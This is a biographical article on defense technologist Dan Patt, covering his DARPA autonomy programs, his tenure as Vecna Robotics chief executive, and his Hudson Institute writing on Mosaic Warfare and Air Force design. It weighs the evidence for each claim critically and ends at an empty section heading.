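# Dan Patt: DARPA program manager, robotics executive and Hudson Institute fellow

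## Engineering training and DARPA programs

Dan Patt is an American aerospace engineer who has managed military research, run a robotics company and, more recently, written on defense technology. In 2012 he joined the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, and in late 2016 or in 2017 he became deputy director of one of its offices. In January 2018 he became chief executive of Vecna Robotics, which makes warehouse robots. He is now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. The 2012 and 2018 dates come from a speaker biography for the Robotics Summit, a trade conference, and his current post comes from his official Hudson Institute biography, *Dan Patt*.

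### Michigan, Boeing and a small aircraft firm

Patt holds a bachelor's degree, a master's and a doctorate from the University of Michigan, all in aerospace engineering according to the Hudson Institute. *Dan Patt*, an unsigned career profile on The Org, lists the master's as systems engineering, while DARPA listed only "engineering" on a staff page archived on 10 November 2016.

Whatever the label on the master's, his early research was on helicopters. A helicopter in slow descent is especially noisy, and shakes, because each rotor blade keeps meeting the swirl of air that another blade has shed. Engineers can counter this by adjusting the blades several times per turn, but the adjustments that quieten a rotor tend to make it vibrate more. In one 1994 test on a model rotor, a cut of 2 decibels in noise came with a rise in vibration of roughly 600 percent. Patt, Liu and Friedmann (2004),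 in *Achieving Simultaneous Reduction of Rotorcraft Vibration and Noise Using Simulation*, tried small movable flaps on the blades instead. Their control algorithm looks for the flap movements $u$ that minimize

$$J = z^{T}Qz + u^{T}Ru$$

Here $z$ is a list of vibration and noise levels, $Q$ sets the weight of each, and $R$ penalizes large flap movements. After each adjustment, the algorithm waits for the rotor to settle, takes new readings and adjusts again. With two flaps on each blade, the simulated rotor became quieter and smoother. The computer simulation left out the airflow around the fuselage, which the three engineers knew could shift vibration levels by about 20 percent.

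Before joining DARPA, Patt worked on unmanned aircraft at Boeing and spent time in the car industry, according to the agency. He then held a senior post at a small research firm that specialized in autonomy and in quickly building prototypes of whole aircraft. DARPA does not name the firm. The most likely match is Karem Aircraft, which The Org lists among his former employers without dates or a job title, but the profile is unsigned and therefore weak evidence.

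### The program manager's job

DARPA is a Department of Defense agency founded in 1958. *Career Profile* (Machine Design, 2008) traced GPS, the stealth fighter and gallium-arsenide semiconductors back to its projects. Companies and laboratories do most of the building under contract. A program manager thinks up a research program, makes the business case for it, checks that it is feasible, chooses the contractors and oversees their work. A successful prototype can go no further unless a military service or another user takes it over, a handover called "transition", so the manager must also find someone to fund the next stage.

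Patt started in the Tactical Technology Office, where he came to manage four programs: Persistent Close Air Support, ALIAS, Tern and Gremlins. All four involved some autonomy, meaning a machine's ability to carry out a task without step-by-step human direction. The degree of autonomy ranged from software that helps a pilot choose a weapon to software that flies the aircraft.

Command and control (C2) and the kill chain also recur in Patt's work. C2 covers the people, procedures and systems commanders use to direct forces. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to acting on it and checking the result. In *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, Patt told Magnuson (2018) that the underlying loop was to sense, decide and act, and that it was at least as old as the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu. His best-known DARPA program was meant to speed up one such chain.

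### Persistent Close Air Support

In close air support, aircraft bomb or fire missiles at targets to help ground troops. A soldier called a joint terminal attack controller directs the aircraft from the ground. DARPA's Persistent Close Air Support (PCAS) program aimed to cut the time this took to six minutes. Under the old method, the controller and pilot talked by radio and, at best, looked at copies of the same paper map. They had to agree by voice on the target's location and could handle only one target at a time, and the aircraft still had to get into position. The process could take up to an hour, during which the target could attack first or leave, according to DARPA's official program page, *PCAS*.

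The agency created the program in July 2010, about two years before Patt arrived, so he inherited it. However, in a promotional profile from the Service to America Medals, an award for federal employees, Steve Walker, then DARPA's deputy director, credits Patt with the idea of using commercial technology to give people in the cockpit and on the ground the same picture. Walker may have been referring to the choice of ordinary tablets.

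PCAS gave troops on the ground Android tablets with mapping software. In the aircraft, a module held navigation, weapons-management and communications equipment, and Patt's team wanted it to fit the standard external rails that many aircraft already have. In DARPA's *Faster, More Precise Airstrikes Within Reach* (2013), he compared this "Smart Rail" to a USB port because a common connection makes new equipment cost less and arrive sooner.

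In a strike with the full system, the controller would mark the target on the tablet, and a digital link would send its position to the aircraft. Onboard software would recommend a route, a weapon and a way of using it. The controller and crew would see the same information and choose the weapon together, and both would have to authorize its release.

The tablets reached troops well before the rest. Between December 2012 and March 2013, DARPA sent 500 of them to units in Afghanistan, loaded with gridded images of the terrain, elevation data and planning tools. According to field reports, they replaced paper maps. Two years later the agency put the number at more than 750. The Marines called their version KILSWITCH and later used thousands of Android tablets. A Navy weapons center was a partner on one application, and the Air Force Research Laboratory, with US Special Operations Command, was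 a partner on another, the Android Tactical Assault Kit (ATAK). The Service to America Medals profile refers to software that Patt "developed", which is better read as software whose development he managed.

According to the same profile, the system reached the military in a few months, rather than the usual five to ten years. That is true of the tablets, counting from Patt's arrival, but the complete system had its first test more than four and a half years after the program began. AINonline's *Raytheon Improves Life for Attack Controllers* (2015) put the whole effort at four and a half years and $85 million.

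That first full test took place on 27 March 2015, during a Marine Corps exercise in the southwestern United States. Bell Helicopter had modified an MV-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, for the test. A controller used a tablet to select a position near an unmanned truck and send it to the Osprey. The weapons officer aboard, who also had a tablet, quickly confirmed the shot with the controller. The Osprey fired a laser-guided Griffin missile without an explosive warhead from 4.5 miles away, and it hit where the crew had directed it. Just over four minutes passed between the controller's first action and impact. DARPA's *Marine Corps Leadership “Very Pleased” with 1st Successful Demonstration* (2015) also stresses that the agency went from a standing start to the demonstration in under 120 days, whereas fitting a new weapon to an aircraft typically takes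 at least a year.

Tests on the A-10, an Air Force attack jet, followed from April to June near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. DARPA counted 50 successful sorties. Ten involved live weapons guided by laser or GPS, and all ten met the six-minute goal. DARPA reported in *PCAS Prototype Completes Successful Tests on A-10 Thunderbolt II Fighter* (2015) that a controller could command a strike with as few as three clicks.

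These are good results on elapsed time, which DARPA had set out to change. They also show that the equipment could work on two very different aircraft. But timing in the March test began when the controller started the request. The test left out earlier steps in the kill chain, including finding a vehicle, working out who is in it and deciding whether it is a proper target. The truck in the training exercise was unmanned, so nobody had to work out who was inside.

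The comparison with the old method is also loose. DARPA claimed a sevenfold speedup over "the half hour or more" that voice and paper required, while its program page gives a tenfold speedup over an hour. DARPA did not report testing crews with radios and maps on the same targets. It also did not publish rates of friendly fire or civilian harm, although the program aimed to reduce both.

After the bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital, Pamela Melroy, deputy director of Patt's office, told the Service to America Medals that the technology was "aimed at never letting that happen again". A shared map guards against the controller and pilot having different places in mind. But if the controller marks the wrong building, the system will pass the error to the aircraft faster than a radio conversation would, with less talk in which somebody might notice it. The joint authorization gives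 some protection, but the tests were not designed to measure how much.

PCAS ended in 2015, but parts of it remained in use. By that September, thousands of people across the services had ATAK. In May 2014, DARPA staff had taken a version to Prescott, Arizona, where firefighters tracked one another's positions in real time during a three-day training demonstration. According to the award profile, the FBI also used it at a Super Bowl, and it helped protect and evacuate embassies in Libya and Yemen. Of Patt's four programs, PCAS had the strongest transition into use, mainly through its tablets, the inexpensive part of the system.

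### ALIAS, Tern and Gremlins

Like PCAS, his other three programs were meant to get more out of aircraft or ships the military already owned by adding something to them, so it wouldn't have to wait for a new fleet.

In April 2014, Patt launched the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), a program to develop a robotic copilot that would let military aircraft fly with smaller crews. Upgrading a military aircraft's electronics and software can cost tens of millions of dollars, so DARPA wanted a removable kit that could be installed in many existing aircraft types, fly a mission from takeoff to landing and handle failures along the way. In DARPA's *ALIAS Seeks to Provide Portable, Flexible Advanced Autopilot Capabilities* (2014), Patt described the pilot's role changing from "a systems operator to a mission supervisor".

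Such a kit has to work the controls of an aircraft its makers did not design, learn that aircraft's procedures quickly, and let the human supervise without watching every dial. Patt's main recorded decision, as he told DARPA (2015), was to pick contractors who could test their equipment on real aircraft, on the ground and in the air, from the start. These tests would otherwise have come last. Doing them early was sensible for a kit meant to fit old aircraft, since problems of fit would show up sooner.

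By December 2016 two contractors, Aurora Flight Sciences and Sikorsky, had each flown their systems on two different aircraft, using two Cessna Caravans, a Diamond DA-42 and an S-76 helicopter between them. They had so far tested responses to system failures only in simulated events on the ground. DARPA chose Sikorsky to continue. Scott Wierzbanowski, by then program manager, said in *ALIAS Pushes the Envelope on Aircraft Automation* (2016) that the work had exceeded its original objectives.

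Patt's initial goal for ALIAS was a smaller crew, and the program continued after he left. In October 2018, when Graham Drozeski was its manager, a pilot at Fort Eustis, Virginia, flew an S-76B with a tablet he had first used three days earlier. DARPA (2018) reported that the helicopter adjusted its landing to avoid a vehicle and later hovered motionless for several minutes. DARPA's *Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System* records that in February 2022 a Black Hawk with Sikorsky's autonomy equipment flew over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody aboard.

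Tern, a program to let destroyers and frigates launch and land their own long-range drones, went less well. Helicopters can use the small decks of such ships but do not fly far or for long, and longer-range aircraft need a carrier or a runway. DARPA chose a "tailsitter" design from a team led by Northrop Grumman. The drone would stand on its tail on the deck, rise straight up on two nose-mounted propellers, tip over into level flight, and reverse the maneuver to land.

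The Navy had tried something similar in the 1950s with a piloted fighter, the Convair XFY-1 Pogo. It flew, but the Navy decided that pilots would need too much training to land it on a moving ship in rough seas. The Navy was also turning to faster jets. In DARPA's *Tern Moves Closer to Full-Scale Demonstration of Unmanned VTOL Aircraft* (2015), Patt said that taking the pilot out, changing the mission and adding precise relative navigation removed many of those difficulties.

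He also worked on the handover from early on. In 2014 DARPA signed an agreement with the Office of Naval Research to run Tern jointly, and the Navy supplied a deputy program manager. Patt said that having a service sign at the outset was "an ideal approach to align objectives" and hoped it would be a model for other programs (DARPA 2014). Two years later he was adding a second test aircraft, partly so the military could try different payloads. DARPA (2016) scheduled flights at sea for late 2018.

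GE Aerospace's *‘Terning’ the T700 vertical* (2018) reports that Tern's propulsion system passed an important ground test in the California desert in January 2018, completing sustained vertical running for the first time. DARPA then transferred the program to the Office of Naval Research, apparently with no firm plans to fly the aircraft, according to Warwick's *Tern UAV Transitions To ONR, But No Flights?* Northrop Grumman was under contract for three demonstrators when the program was terminated, according to a photograph caption in Warwick's *DARPA/ONR To Develop VTOL Successor To ScanEagle*. The agreement that Patt had held up as a model led to a formal transition, but not to the commitment to pay for flights that the program needed by then.

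The fourth program, Gremlins, was named after the imaginary imps that Allied pilots adopted as good luck charms in the Second World War. Bombers, transports or fighters would release groups of drones while out of range of enemy defenses. The drones would do the dangerous part of the mission, and an aircraft would then recover them in flight so that, unlike missiles, they could be reused. During Patt's tenure, four companies won the first contracts: General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Dynetics and Composite Engineering. According to ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Awards Gremlins Program Phase 1 Contracts to 4 Companies*, they were to work out launch and recovery techniques and airframe designs. Gremlins continued after Patt left the agency, and in 2018 Magnuson still described it as something DARPA envisioned.

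### Deputy director, and the 2017 modernization work

The Robotics Summit biography dates Patt's promotion to office leadership to 2016, but other records suggest that it could only have happened late that year. He was speaking as the ALIAS program manager on 19 October 2016, in New Equipment Digest's *Robotic Co-pilot Demonstrated By Aurora Flight Sciences* (2016). The staff page archived on 10 November still listed him in the Tactical Technology Office, and DARPA's Tern announcement a week later quoted him as program manager. By 23 December, Wierzbanowski was speaking for ALIAS. Patt appears as deputy director of the Strategic Technology Office in August 2017, in C4ISRNET's *DARPA's mosaic warfare concept turns complexity into asymmetric advantage* (2017). The promotion therefore probably came between mid-November 2016 and mid-August 2017, and the change of manager at ALIAS hints that it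 came early in that period.

Patt's new job was broader than that of a program manager, who oversees a handful of projects. He now helped direct a portfolio that covered command and control, decision aids, communications, surveillance and electronic warfare. The Robotics Summit biography puts it at nearly $500 million a year. In this job, he and the office's director, Tom Burns, launched Mosaic Warfare, a concept for combining many small crewed and uncrewed units as needed.

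According to his Hudson Institute biography, Patt also worked that year for the deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, to define a new modernization initiative for the department as part of the effort behind the 2018 National Defense Strategy. The biography states that he "supported" the deputy secretary "in leading" the effort, so it is unclear how much of the direction was his. It does not name the initiative or describe what it recommended.

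## Vecna Robotics, 2018 to 2019

On 8 January 2018, Vecna Robotics announced that it had appointed Patt chief executive, effective immediately. The company, then based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made self-driving vehicles for warehouses and factories, and software to direct them. Patt was leaving DARPA for a business of about 60 people that had never raised venture capital.

Online shopping was growing fast, and investors had backed a string of start-ups since Amazon bought the warehouse-robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012. Patt conceded in an interview for Xconomy's *From DARPA to Vecna* (2018) that the market was "a crowded space". He said he had taken the job partly because Vecna's technology impressed him, and he also liked the company's stated aim of steering automation to benefit humanity.

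### Vehicles and the software that directs them

According to the appointment announcement, Vecna Robotics had launched its line of robots in spring 2017. The robots moved boxes, bins, shelves and pallets, and one type, the tugger, towed trains of carts. Six tuggers hauled goods too bulky for conveyor belts, such as car tires and canoes, at a FedEx center in Kernersville, North Carolina. According to *Quiet Inroads in Robotics* (Tobe, 2018), workers loaded the trailers behind a robot and pressed a button to send it off. The robot steered with lasers, cameras and other sensors. It stopped when a person or vehicle got in the way, and sometimes found another route.

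VentureBeat reported in January 2020 that Vecna Robotics' parent company, Vecna Technologies, had received money from the US Army, DARPA and other agencies to develop BEAR, a humanoid robot for rescuing wounded soldiers. Vecna later reused BEAR's autonomy software in delivery vehicles. It also offered an "Autonomy Kit", a general-purpose controller meant to turn forklifts, floor cleaners and earthmoving machines into robots. The kit resembled Patt's ALIAS program at DARPA in that respect.

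It is unclear how widely customers used the robots. Tobe wrote in March 2018 that thousands were at work worldwide, but the line had been on sale for only about a year, and the company's 2019 revenue was $6 million. Even if only 2,000 robots were in use, that would be $3,000 per robot, including any new sales. Either Tobe counted older or much simpler machines, or his figure was too high.

The other half of the product was software that could assign a job to a robot or a person, depending on which would do it better. Daniel Theobald, a co-founder of the parent company, described it to Xconomy in April 2017, nine months before Patt arrived. A person might be better if an order included a mix of objects too complicated for a robot to pick up, for instance, or if a robot had to drive so slowly for safety that a person would be quicker. The software could also direct other manufacturers' robots,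 which mattered to customers who had bought machines from several companies and struggled to manage them together.

### Remote staff and "assisted machine learning"

Vecna's robots drove among people and forklifts, where they could get stuck. Patt told Xconomy that the robots found their own way while a remote team supervised them, and that someone on the team could take control if a robot had a problem. Over time, the software could learn from the robots' experiences and become more capable. Patt called this "assisted machine learning".

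The arrangement lets a company put robots to work before their software can handle every situation, and engineers can learn from the failures what to fix. But the remote staff cost money, and one person can look after many robots only if each seldom needs help, so the savings depend on the learning reducing interventions. Patt gave no figure for how often staff stepped in, and he didn't explain whether the software learned from the corrections people made or from the robots' data more generally. In a release of 28 November 2018, Vecna Robotics promised a "continuous improvement cycle" but included no measurements. By January 2020, it had a system named Beacon that collected data from robots as they worked and fed it back to them, according to VentureBeat.

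In 2026, after eight more years of development, Vecna Robotics was still advertising a live remote "Command Center" that operates around the clock. Karl Iagnemma, its current chief executive, describes the center as customer support in Automated Warehouse's *Vecna Robotics CEO reflects on a year in office*, so its staff may do much besides rescuing robots.

### Starting small

Patt argued that companies in his industry had "struggled with product maturity". Some products required big changes to the customer's infrastructure, so customers had to invest heavily before they saw any benefit. Others were "brittle", meaning they stopped working when conditions changed slightly.

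These faults are connected. Rebuilding a warehouse around robots makes it more predictable, so simpler robots can work there, while robots in an unmodified warehouse have to handle whatever turns up in the aisles. Vecna sold its vehicles for "unstructured" warehouses, and its remote staff could make up for some of the vehicles' brittleness.

Patt sold the robots by letting customers start with a small installation, which kept the initial cost and risk down. He said the people working around the system would come to trust it as it improved, and that the robots would become more reliable and customers would eventually depend on them.

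This is a sensible way to win a first order, but the customer can stop after the trial. VentureBeat cited a survey of 100 companies in which a quarter had piloted robots in a limited number of warehouses in 2019. Iagnemma later told Automated Warehouse that proofs of concept are not hard and that "the real challenge is in scaling and expanding with customers". When he took over as CEO in November 2024, he told Demaitre (2024) that he still saw "little market penetration" for automation in logistics (*Vecna Robotics raises funding, names industry veteran Karl Iagnemma CEO*).

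Vecna has had more success in avoiding big changes to the building, and now says its systems need no fixed infrastructure. They do need some equipment beyond the robots. According to SiliconANGLE's *Industrial automation startup Vecna Robotics raises $14.5M, appoints new CEO* (2024), the robots communicate over a private 5G network that the company provides.

### Automation and jobs

Patt said that automation would "absolutely" cause wide disruption in the labor market and that "it's going to be a painful time". Xconomy contrasted him with robotics executives who played down the effects on workers. He believed that people in the industry had a responsibility to steer automation in a beneficial direction, and that a well-designed system could "elevate the humans" by creating different and perhaps more satisfying jobs that used their minds and creativity. He also expected warehouses and factories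 to keep needing people.

Vecna's software supported this idea to some extent, since it could assign people the work they did better than robots. A customer also reported a benefit of the kind Patt had in mind. *Vecna Robotics closes $50M Series B for logistics automation* (Crowe, 2020) quotes Daniel Schwartz, a regional vice president at the medical-supplies company Medline, who said the robots took "a lot of dead travel" out of employees' days and left them more time for skilled work. His remark is a manager's view and not a survey of the staff.

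But buyers also wanted these machines to save on wages. Tobe listed lower labor costs for drivers among the main advantages of autonomous forklifts and tuggers. When a robot saves an hour of walking or driving, the employer decides whether to give the worker something better to do or to employ fewer people, though a designer can make the first choice easier. Patt did not tell Xconomy what should happen to workers who lost their jobs, or who should pay for retraining.

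### The co-founder claim

Patt's Hudson Institute biography says he "cofounded and was CEO of" Vecna Robotics, and his author page at DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, also calls him a co-founder. The 2018 announcement says the company "appointed" him and calls Theobald a co-founder. Publicity from Patt's time there, including his Robotics Summit biography and the release *The University of Michigan Recognizes Dan Patt CEO of Vecna Robotics* (2018), calls him chief executive.

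Deborah and Daniel Theobald founded the parent company in 1998. According to MIT News' *Using robotics to supercharge health care*, Daniel spun out the robotics business in 2017. Other accounts put the split in 2018, probably because it happened in stages:

- By April 2017, the parent had reorganized its businesses into wholly owned subsidiaries, but Theobald told Xconomy that it was still completing the formation of the robotics one.
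- In January 2018, the appointment announcement described Vecna Robotics as already spun out, while Xconomy still called it a division of the parent.
- In March 2018, Tobe reported that the parent had spun off 60 employees earlier that year "to found and operate" Vecna Robotics. VentureBeat also dates its incorporation to 2018, as a wholly owned subsidiary.
- In August 2018, outside investors bought shares, so the parent could no longer have been the sole owner.
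- In November 2018, Vecna Robotics announced that it had "recently separated" and was now a standalone company.

This sequence probably explains the later title. Patt ran the business while it became independent, and a spokeswoman told Xconomy that he was the division's first chief executive. He can therefore reasonably claim a part in founding the separate company, at least in a loose sense.

However, Vecna already had robots on sale and large customers when Patt arrived. Theobald had also already planned to bring in investors, telling Xconomy in April 2017 that he hoped to raise at least $10 million. In later trade coverage, Crowe and Demaitre name Theobald as the founder, and Demaitre lists Patt only among the previous chief executives. Two biographies call Patt a co-founder, but neither explains why. The dated records best support describing him as the first chief executive.

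### Funding and departure

Vecna Robotics raised $13.5 million in August 2018, the investment Theobald had planned for. Patt confirmed that Drive Capital, a venture firm in Columbus, Ohio, had led the round. Engel reported in *Vecna Robotics Grabs $13.5M as Logistics Robots Stay Hot* that it was the first outside equity investment in any Vecna business. Until then the parent company had mostly funded itself, apart from grants. The sum was modest for the field, where Fetch Robotics, Locus Robotics and 6 River Systems had each recently raised $25 million.

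The company grew during Patt's tenure, from about 60 employees early in 2018 to about 90 by January 2020, though these dates do not match his tenure exactly. During 2019 it installed robots at large distribution centers for customers including FedEx Ground, DHL Supply Chain and Medline. Patt ran the company for roughly the first two-thirds of that year. While there, he published his first article with Bryan Clark, the defense analyst who became his main co-author.

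Patt stepped down in September 2019, the month Vecna opened a new headquarters in nearby Waltham. The Robot Report's *Vecna Robotics names Craig Malloy CEO* (2021) gives the date of his departure but no reason for it. Crowe and VentureBeat do not mention him in their articles on the company's next funding round, and neither Patt nor Vecna appears to have publicly explained why he left.

That $50 million round came in January 2020, about four months after Patt left. Blackhorn Ventures led it, and Drive Capital invested again. By then Theobald was chief executive. Patt may have taken part in early talks, since a deal of this size can take months to arrange, but no account credits him with it. The $13.5 million round is therefore the only one that clearly belongs to his tenure, and it amounts to about 7 percent of the roughly $200 million that SiliconANGLE reported the company had raised by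 November 2024.

Craig Malloy succeeded Theobald in June 2021, and Iagnemma took over in November 2024. In September 2026 the company, still in Waltham, raised another $31 million in a round led by the investment firm Unless, according to raising.fi's *Vecna Robotics Secures $31 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2026). Vecna Robotics now centers its business on CaseFlow, a system that coordinates people and robots as they collect cases of goods in a warehouse.

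## Writing on force design with Bryan Clark

While Patt ran Vecna Robotics, he was a nonresident senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense think tank in Washington. Bryan Clark, a senior fellow there, had served on Navy submarines and later led the development of the service's strategy as special assistant to its top admiral. The two began writing about force design, the choice of what units and equipment a military has and how they fit together.

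Clark and Patt published their first article together in April 2019 in the online journal Over the Horizon, with Harrison Schramm, a former Navy helicopter pilot who specializes in the mathematics of military operations. They complained that the Pentagon was using AI to speed up old jobs. Project Maven, for example, used it to interpret images faster but left mission planning unchanged. The three wanted software that could quickly combine small units, then recombine them before an enemy had worked out what they were doing. In a longer study the following February, they called this decision-centric warfare, an approach that seeks to win by deciding faster and better than the enemy, more than by destroying its forces.

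Clark and Patt both later moved to the Hudson Institute, where Patt was an adjunct fellow and then a senior fellow. Clark now directs the Hudson center where Patt works.

### Mosaic Warfare

*Mosaic Warfare* (February 2020), by Clark, Patt and Schramm, is about a concept that Patt and Tom Burns had launched at DARPA in 2017. Mosaic Warfare is a form of decision-centric warfare that relies on AI to help commanders combine their units. DARPA paid for the study, and two people at the agency guided the work. The three disclosed the funding and Patt's former job, but their study can't count as an independent test of the concept.

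The US military relies on a fairly small number of expensive ships, aircraft and troop formations, most of which carry their own sensors and weapons. Commanders can combine them in only a few ways, which an enemy can learn to recognize. Clark and colleagues proposed replacing some of these forces with a larger number of simpler units, such as a frigate and several uncrewed vessels in place of three destroyers. This approach, Mosaic Warfare, would let commanders keep building new kill chains, whereas Persistent Close Air Support had sped up one kind.

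A force in many pieces is hard to direct, because staff officers now assemble plans largely by hand. In Mosaic Warfare, software would do much of this work:

1. A human commander decides on the overall approach and enters the tasks, with their location, timing, priority and acceptable risk, along with an estimate of the enemy's strength.
2. The software identifies the units that are still in communication, and the commander picks the ones it may use.
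3. Each unit sends data such as its position, equipment and condition. The software treats these as bids in an auction and matches units to tasks, much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers to passengers.
4. The software proposes one or more plans, each with a set of units and tactics for every task.
5. The commander chooses a plan, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.
6. Staff officers send out the orders, a job the software might later take over, and the units report back on the results.

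The second step is to let the chain of command follow whatever communications still work. Militaries generally decide who commands whom and then try to build a network to suit, but Clark and colleagues expected enemies to jam such networks. Under their approach, a junior officer cut off from headquarters would command the units within reach, using software in place of a planning staff.

The advantage they were after is optionality, the number and variety of courses of action open to a force. They measured part of it by counting possible kill chains. In the simplest case, a group has $s$ sensors, $c$ command posts and $w$ weapons, all of which can connect, and the number of chains is

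$$N = s \times c \times w$$

Three ships that use only their own equipment have three chains. Dividing the same equipment among nine units that can all connect gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 chains, so an enemy has more to prepare for. But the count treats all 27 as equally useful, and jamming a single command post would remove nine of them.

### The 2020 wargames

CSBA tested the idea in three wargames set around 2035. One team commanded traditional forces and planned in the usual way. The other had a Mosaic force of roughly equal overall capability, split among three planning cells, each with a simplified version of the software. In the first game, players had to evacuate civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and support its government. In the second, they faced a regional power attacking US allies. In the third and hardest, they had to attack radars, missiles and aircraft that a strong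 enemy had based in Tanzania and Kenya.

Both teams began the third game by striking in many places at once. The traditional team lost so many of its expensive units that it could then run only one operation at a time, and it never met its objectives. The Mosaic team met its objectives after two of the three phases. It lost more units than the traditional team, but most were small or uncrewed, and together they cost less than a third as much. Its cells also planned faster and took more actions at once.

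These results depend heavily on the setup. Clark and colleagues assumed that engineers had already solved the hard problems of supply, communications, AI and autonomy. The Mosaic team had more players, which may have helped it do more. Its far higher score for "complexity", the logarithm of the number of possible kill chains, follows almost directly from breaking a force into pieces that can connect.

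The biggest gap in the games is that nobody played the enemy. The opposing forces followed a script, which the umpires sometimes adjusted, so the games could not show whether a Mosaic force confuses enemy commanders, the central claim of decision-centric warfare. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested this claim.

Players soon accepted most of the software's plans, which Clark and colleagues took as evidence that commanders can come to trust such a system. But under the rules, players who rejected a plan could not build another by hand. Players also relied on a single score for each plan, although it was not a true measure of the force's capability, and they tended to approve plans without much question. If commanders did the same in a real war, their right to choose would be a weak safeguard.

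Clark and colleagues themselves warned that a scattered force whose purpose is hard to read may look to an enemy like preparation for an attack, or like weakness. Either impression could lead the enemy to strike first. Partly for this reason, they wanted to keep traditional units alongside the small ones.

### Attrition and the war in Ukraine

Attrition means destroying an enemy's forces until it can no longer fight. In their 2019 article, Clark and colleagues wrote that China and Russia were relying less on attrition and more on undermining their opponents' decisions. They cited propaganda, political warfare and threats of escalation as evidence. On deterrence, the 2020 study added that an enemy can answer a force built for attrition by building more and better weapons, but it is less obvious how to prepare for a force that keeps changing shape. In 2021, Clark and Patt argued that attrition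 was declining as a way to win.

Russia invaded Ukraine the following February. The war turned into years of attrition, with both armies rapidly using up soldiers, shells and drones. Russia was one of the two countries whose behavior was supposed to show the trend, so the claim was a poor forecast.

It held up better as advice on what to buy. In *Airpower for the Post-Dominance World* (2025), Clark and Patt concluded that ground forces can contest the air well enough to keep crewed aircraft away. In *The New Airpower Advantage* (2025), they pointed to Russia's large traditional military struggling against a Ukrainian force that "essentially didn't exist three years ago". That is an exaggeration, since Ukraine had a substantial army before the invasion, but it has built most of its drone force since.

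Both observations support using cheap, dispersed units and adapting quickly, but neither shows that attrition matters less. Cheap units are useful in Ukraine partly because each side can afford to lose them and make more. The Mosaic team in the 2020 wargame won in much the same way, by taking losses it could bear.

Patt later came close to conceding the point. In *Flipping the Script*, Walton and Patt (2026) found that "modern warfare can be highly attritionary" and called for weapons that factories could produce in large numbers. *Out of Ammo*, by Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026), was not a reply to Patt, but its evidence supports the same conclusion. It reports that the US-Israeli war with Iran severely depleted American stocks of interceptors and guided munitions, and it urges the Pentagon to buy cheap drones and sensors at scale. If the United States can run short of weapons in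 a war with Iran, it has to plan for attrition against China.

### From the hedge force to a new Air Force design

At Hudson, Clark and Patt proposed a "hedge force" of specialized units for a rare but very dangerous event, such as a sudden invasion of Taiwan. They noted that US air forces were deployed at peak intensity for only about 5 percent of the time between 1943 and 2010, mostly in the Second World War. That history is little guide to how likely a war over Taiwan is now. They argued that if the Pentagon shaped the whole military around Taiwan, it would be poorly prepared for everything else. They would keep a general-purpose force for most situations and station low-cost, mostly uncrewed units near Taiwan to blunt an invasion. In Hudson's earlier modeling, combining such units with bombers and submarines cut projected US attrition from as much as 90 percent to 18 percent.

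In 2025 they applied the idea to the Air Force, which they divided into three parts. An "edge force" of small, mobile ground teams would fire missiles and drones from close to the enemy. A "pulse force" of bombers would strike from long range in bursts. The "core force" of fighters, tankers and support aircraft, which is most of today's Air Force, would enter in strength only after the other two had weakened the enemy. Clark and Patt wanted to shrink the core force to pay for the other two.

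Clark and Patt reported that in Hudson's modeling, about 60 percent of the Chinese assault force survived to carry out landings under the traditional approach, while only one vessel from a first wave of nearly 300 survived under the new design. But a ship can land its troops before it sinks, so the number of surviving ships is a poor guide to whether an invasion failed. The 2026 report used a better measure, the number of shiploads that reached the shore.

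### The 2026 Air Force report

Patt wrote the February 2026 report with Timothy Walton, a Hudson colleague, and Clark guided the project. Patt had business ties to the field he was writing about. According to the report's biographical note, he also supported strategy at STR, a national security technology company, and technology investing at Thomas H. Lee Partners.

In the report's scenario, China invades Taiwan around 2035. The United States has a week's warning, and China opens with missile and air strikes on bases across the Pacific. Walton and Patt estimated that China would need about 74,000 soldiers ashore to secure a lodgment, a foothold large enough for the force to defend and supply itself. That would take 322 shiploads, only 8 percent more than China's 297 landing vessels could carry in one trip. The AVENTOR computer model simulated the first week of the war with four versions of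 the US Air Force.

The baseline is the Air Force's current plan. The second version adds nearly 500 aircraft, more weapons and more flying hours. The "balanced" version keeps the baseline's aircraft and spends the extra money on protecting airfields, creating an edge force, buying weapons and improving readiness. A budget-neutral version has about 200 fewer aircraft than the baseline and roughly half the balanced version's edge force and airfield improvements.

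| US force | Extra cost over ten years | Shiploads landed (322 needed) | US aircraft lost | Airfields fighters could still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 380 | 14% | 45% |
| More of the same | About $100 billion | 341 | 16% | 35% |
| Balanced | $75–100 billion | 139 | 6% | 95% |
| Balanced, budget-neutral | None | 205 | 13% | 75% |

China won against the first two forces and lost to the others. The extra aircraft in the second force made little difference because they had to use the same exposed airfields. China hit the crowded bases harder and destroyed 446 aircraft on the ground, compared with about 320 in the baseline force. Tankers also ran short, and the larger force received only 51 percent of the refuelings it wanted, down from 80 percent.

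The balanced force lost 105 aircraft on the ground even though it had 300 hardened shelters, protected fuel tanks, more runway repair teams and extra Patriot air defense batteries. Its bombers could use some bases closer to Taiwan, so they flew more often. The table shows losses as shares of the whole Air Force. The balanced force lost 25 percent of the aircraft it committed to the campaign, compared with 57 percent for the baseline.

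The edge force is the newest part of the design, but it seems to have done less to stop the landing than the bombers and their bases. When Walton and Patt halved it, their measure of success against the landing fell by only about 1 percent, while the ratio of Chinese to US aircraft losses fell by 68 percent. The ground units therefore mattered mostly for the air battle. In the simulation, the edge force used up its long-range antiaircraft missiles within 36 hours on average. Walton and Patt asked analysts to examine closely whether China could find ways to counter the ground units.

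The simulation is also weak evidence for decision-centric warfare. Much of the balanced force's advantage came from concrete, fuel and interceptors. Walton and Patt counted possible kill chains as a measure of optionality, and the average rose from 715 for the baseline to 2,631 for the balanced force. But their description of AVENTOR, which covers airfield attacks, air and naval combat, landings and the timing of operations, doesn't mention how fast either side's commanders decide.

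### How far to trust the simulation

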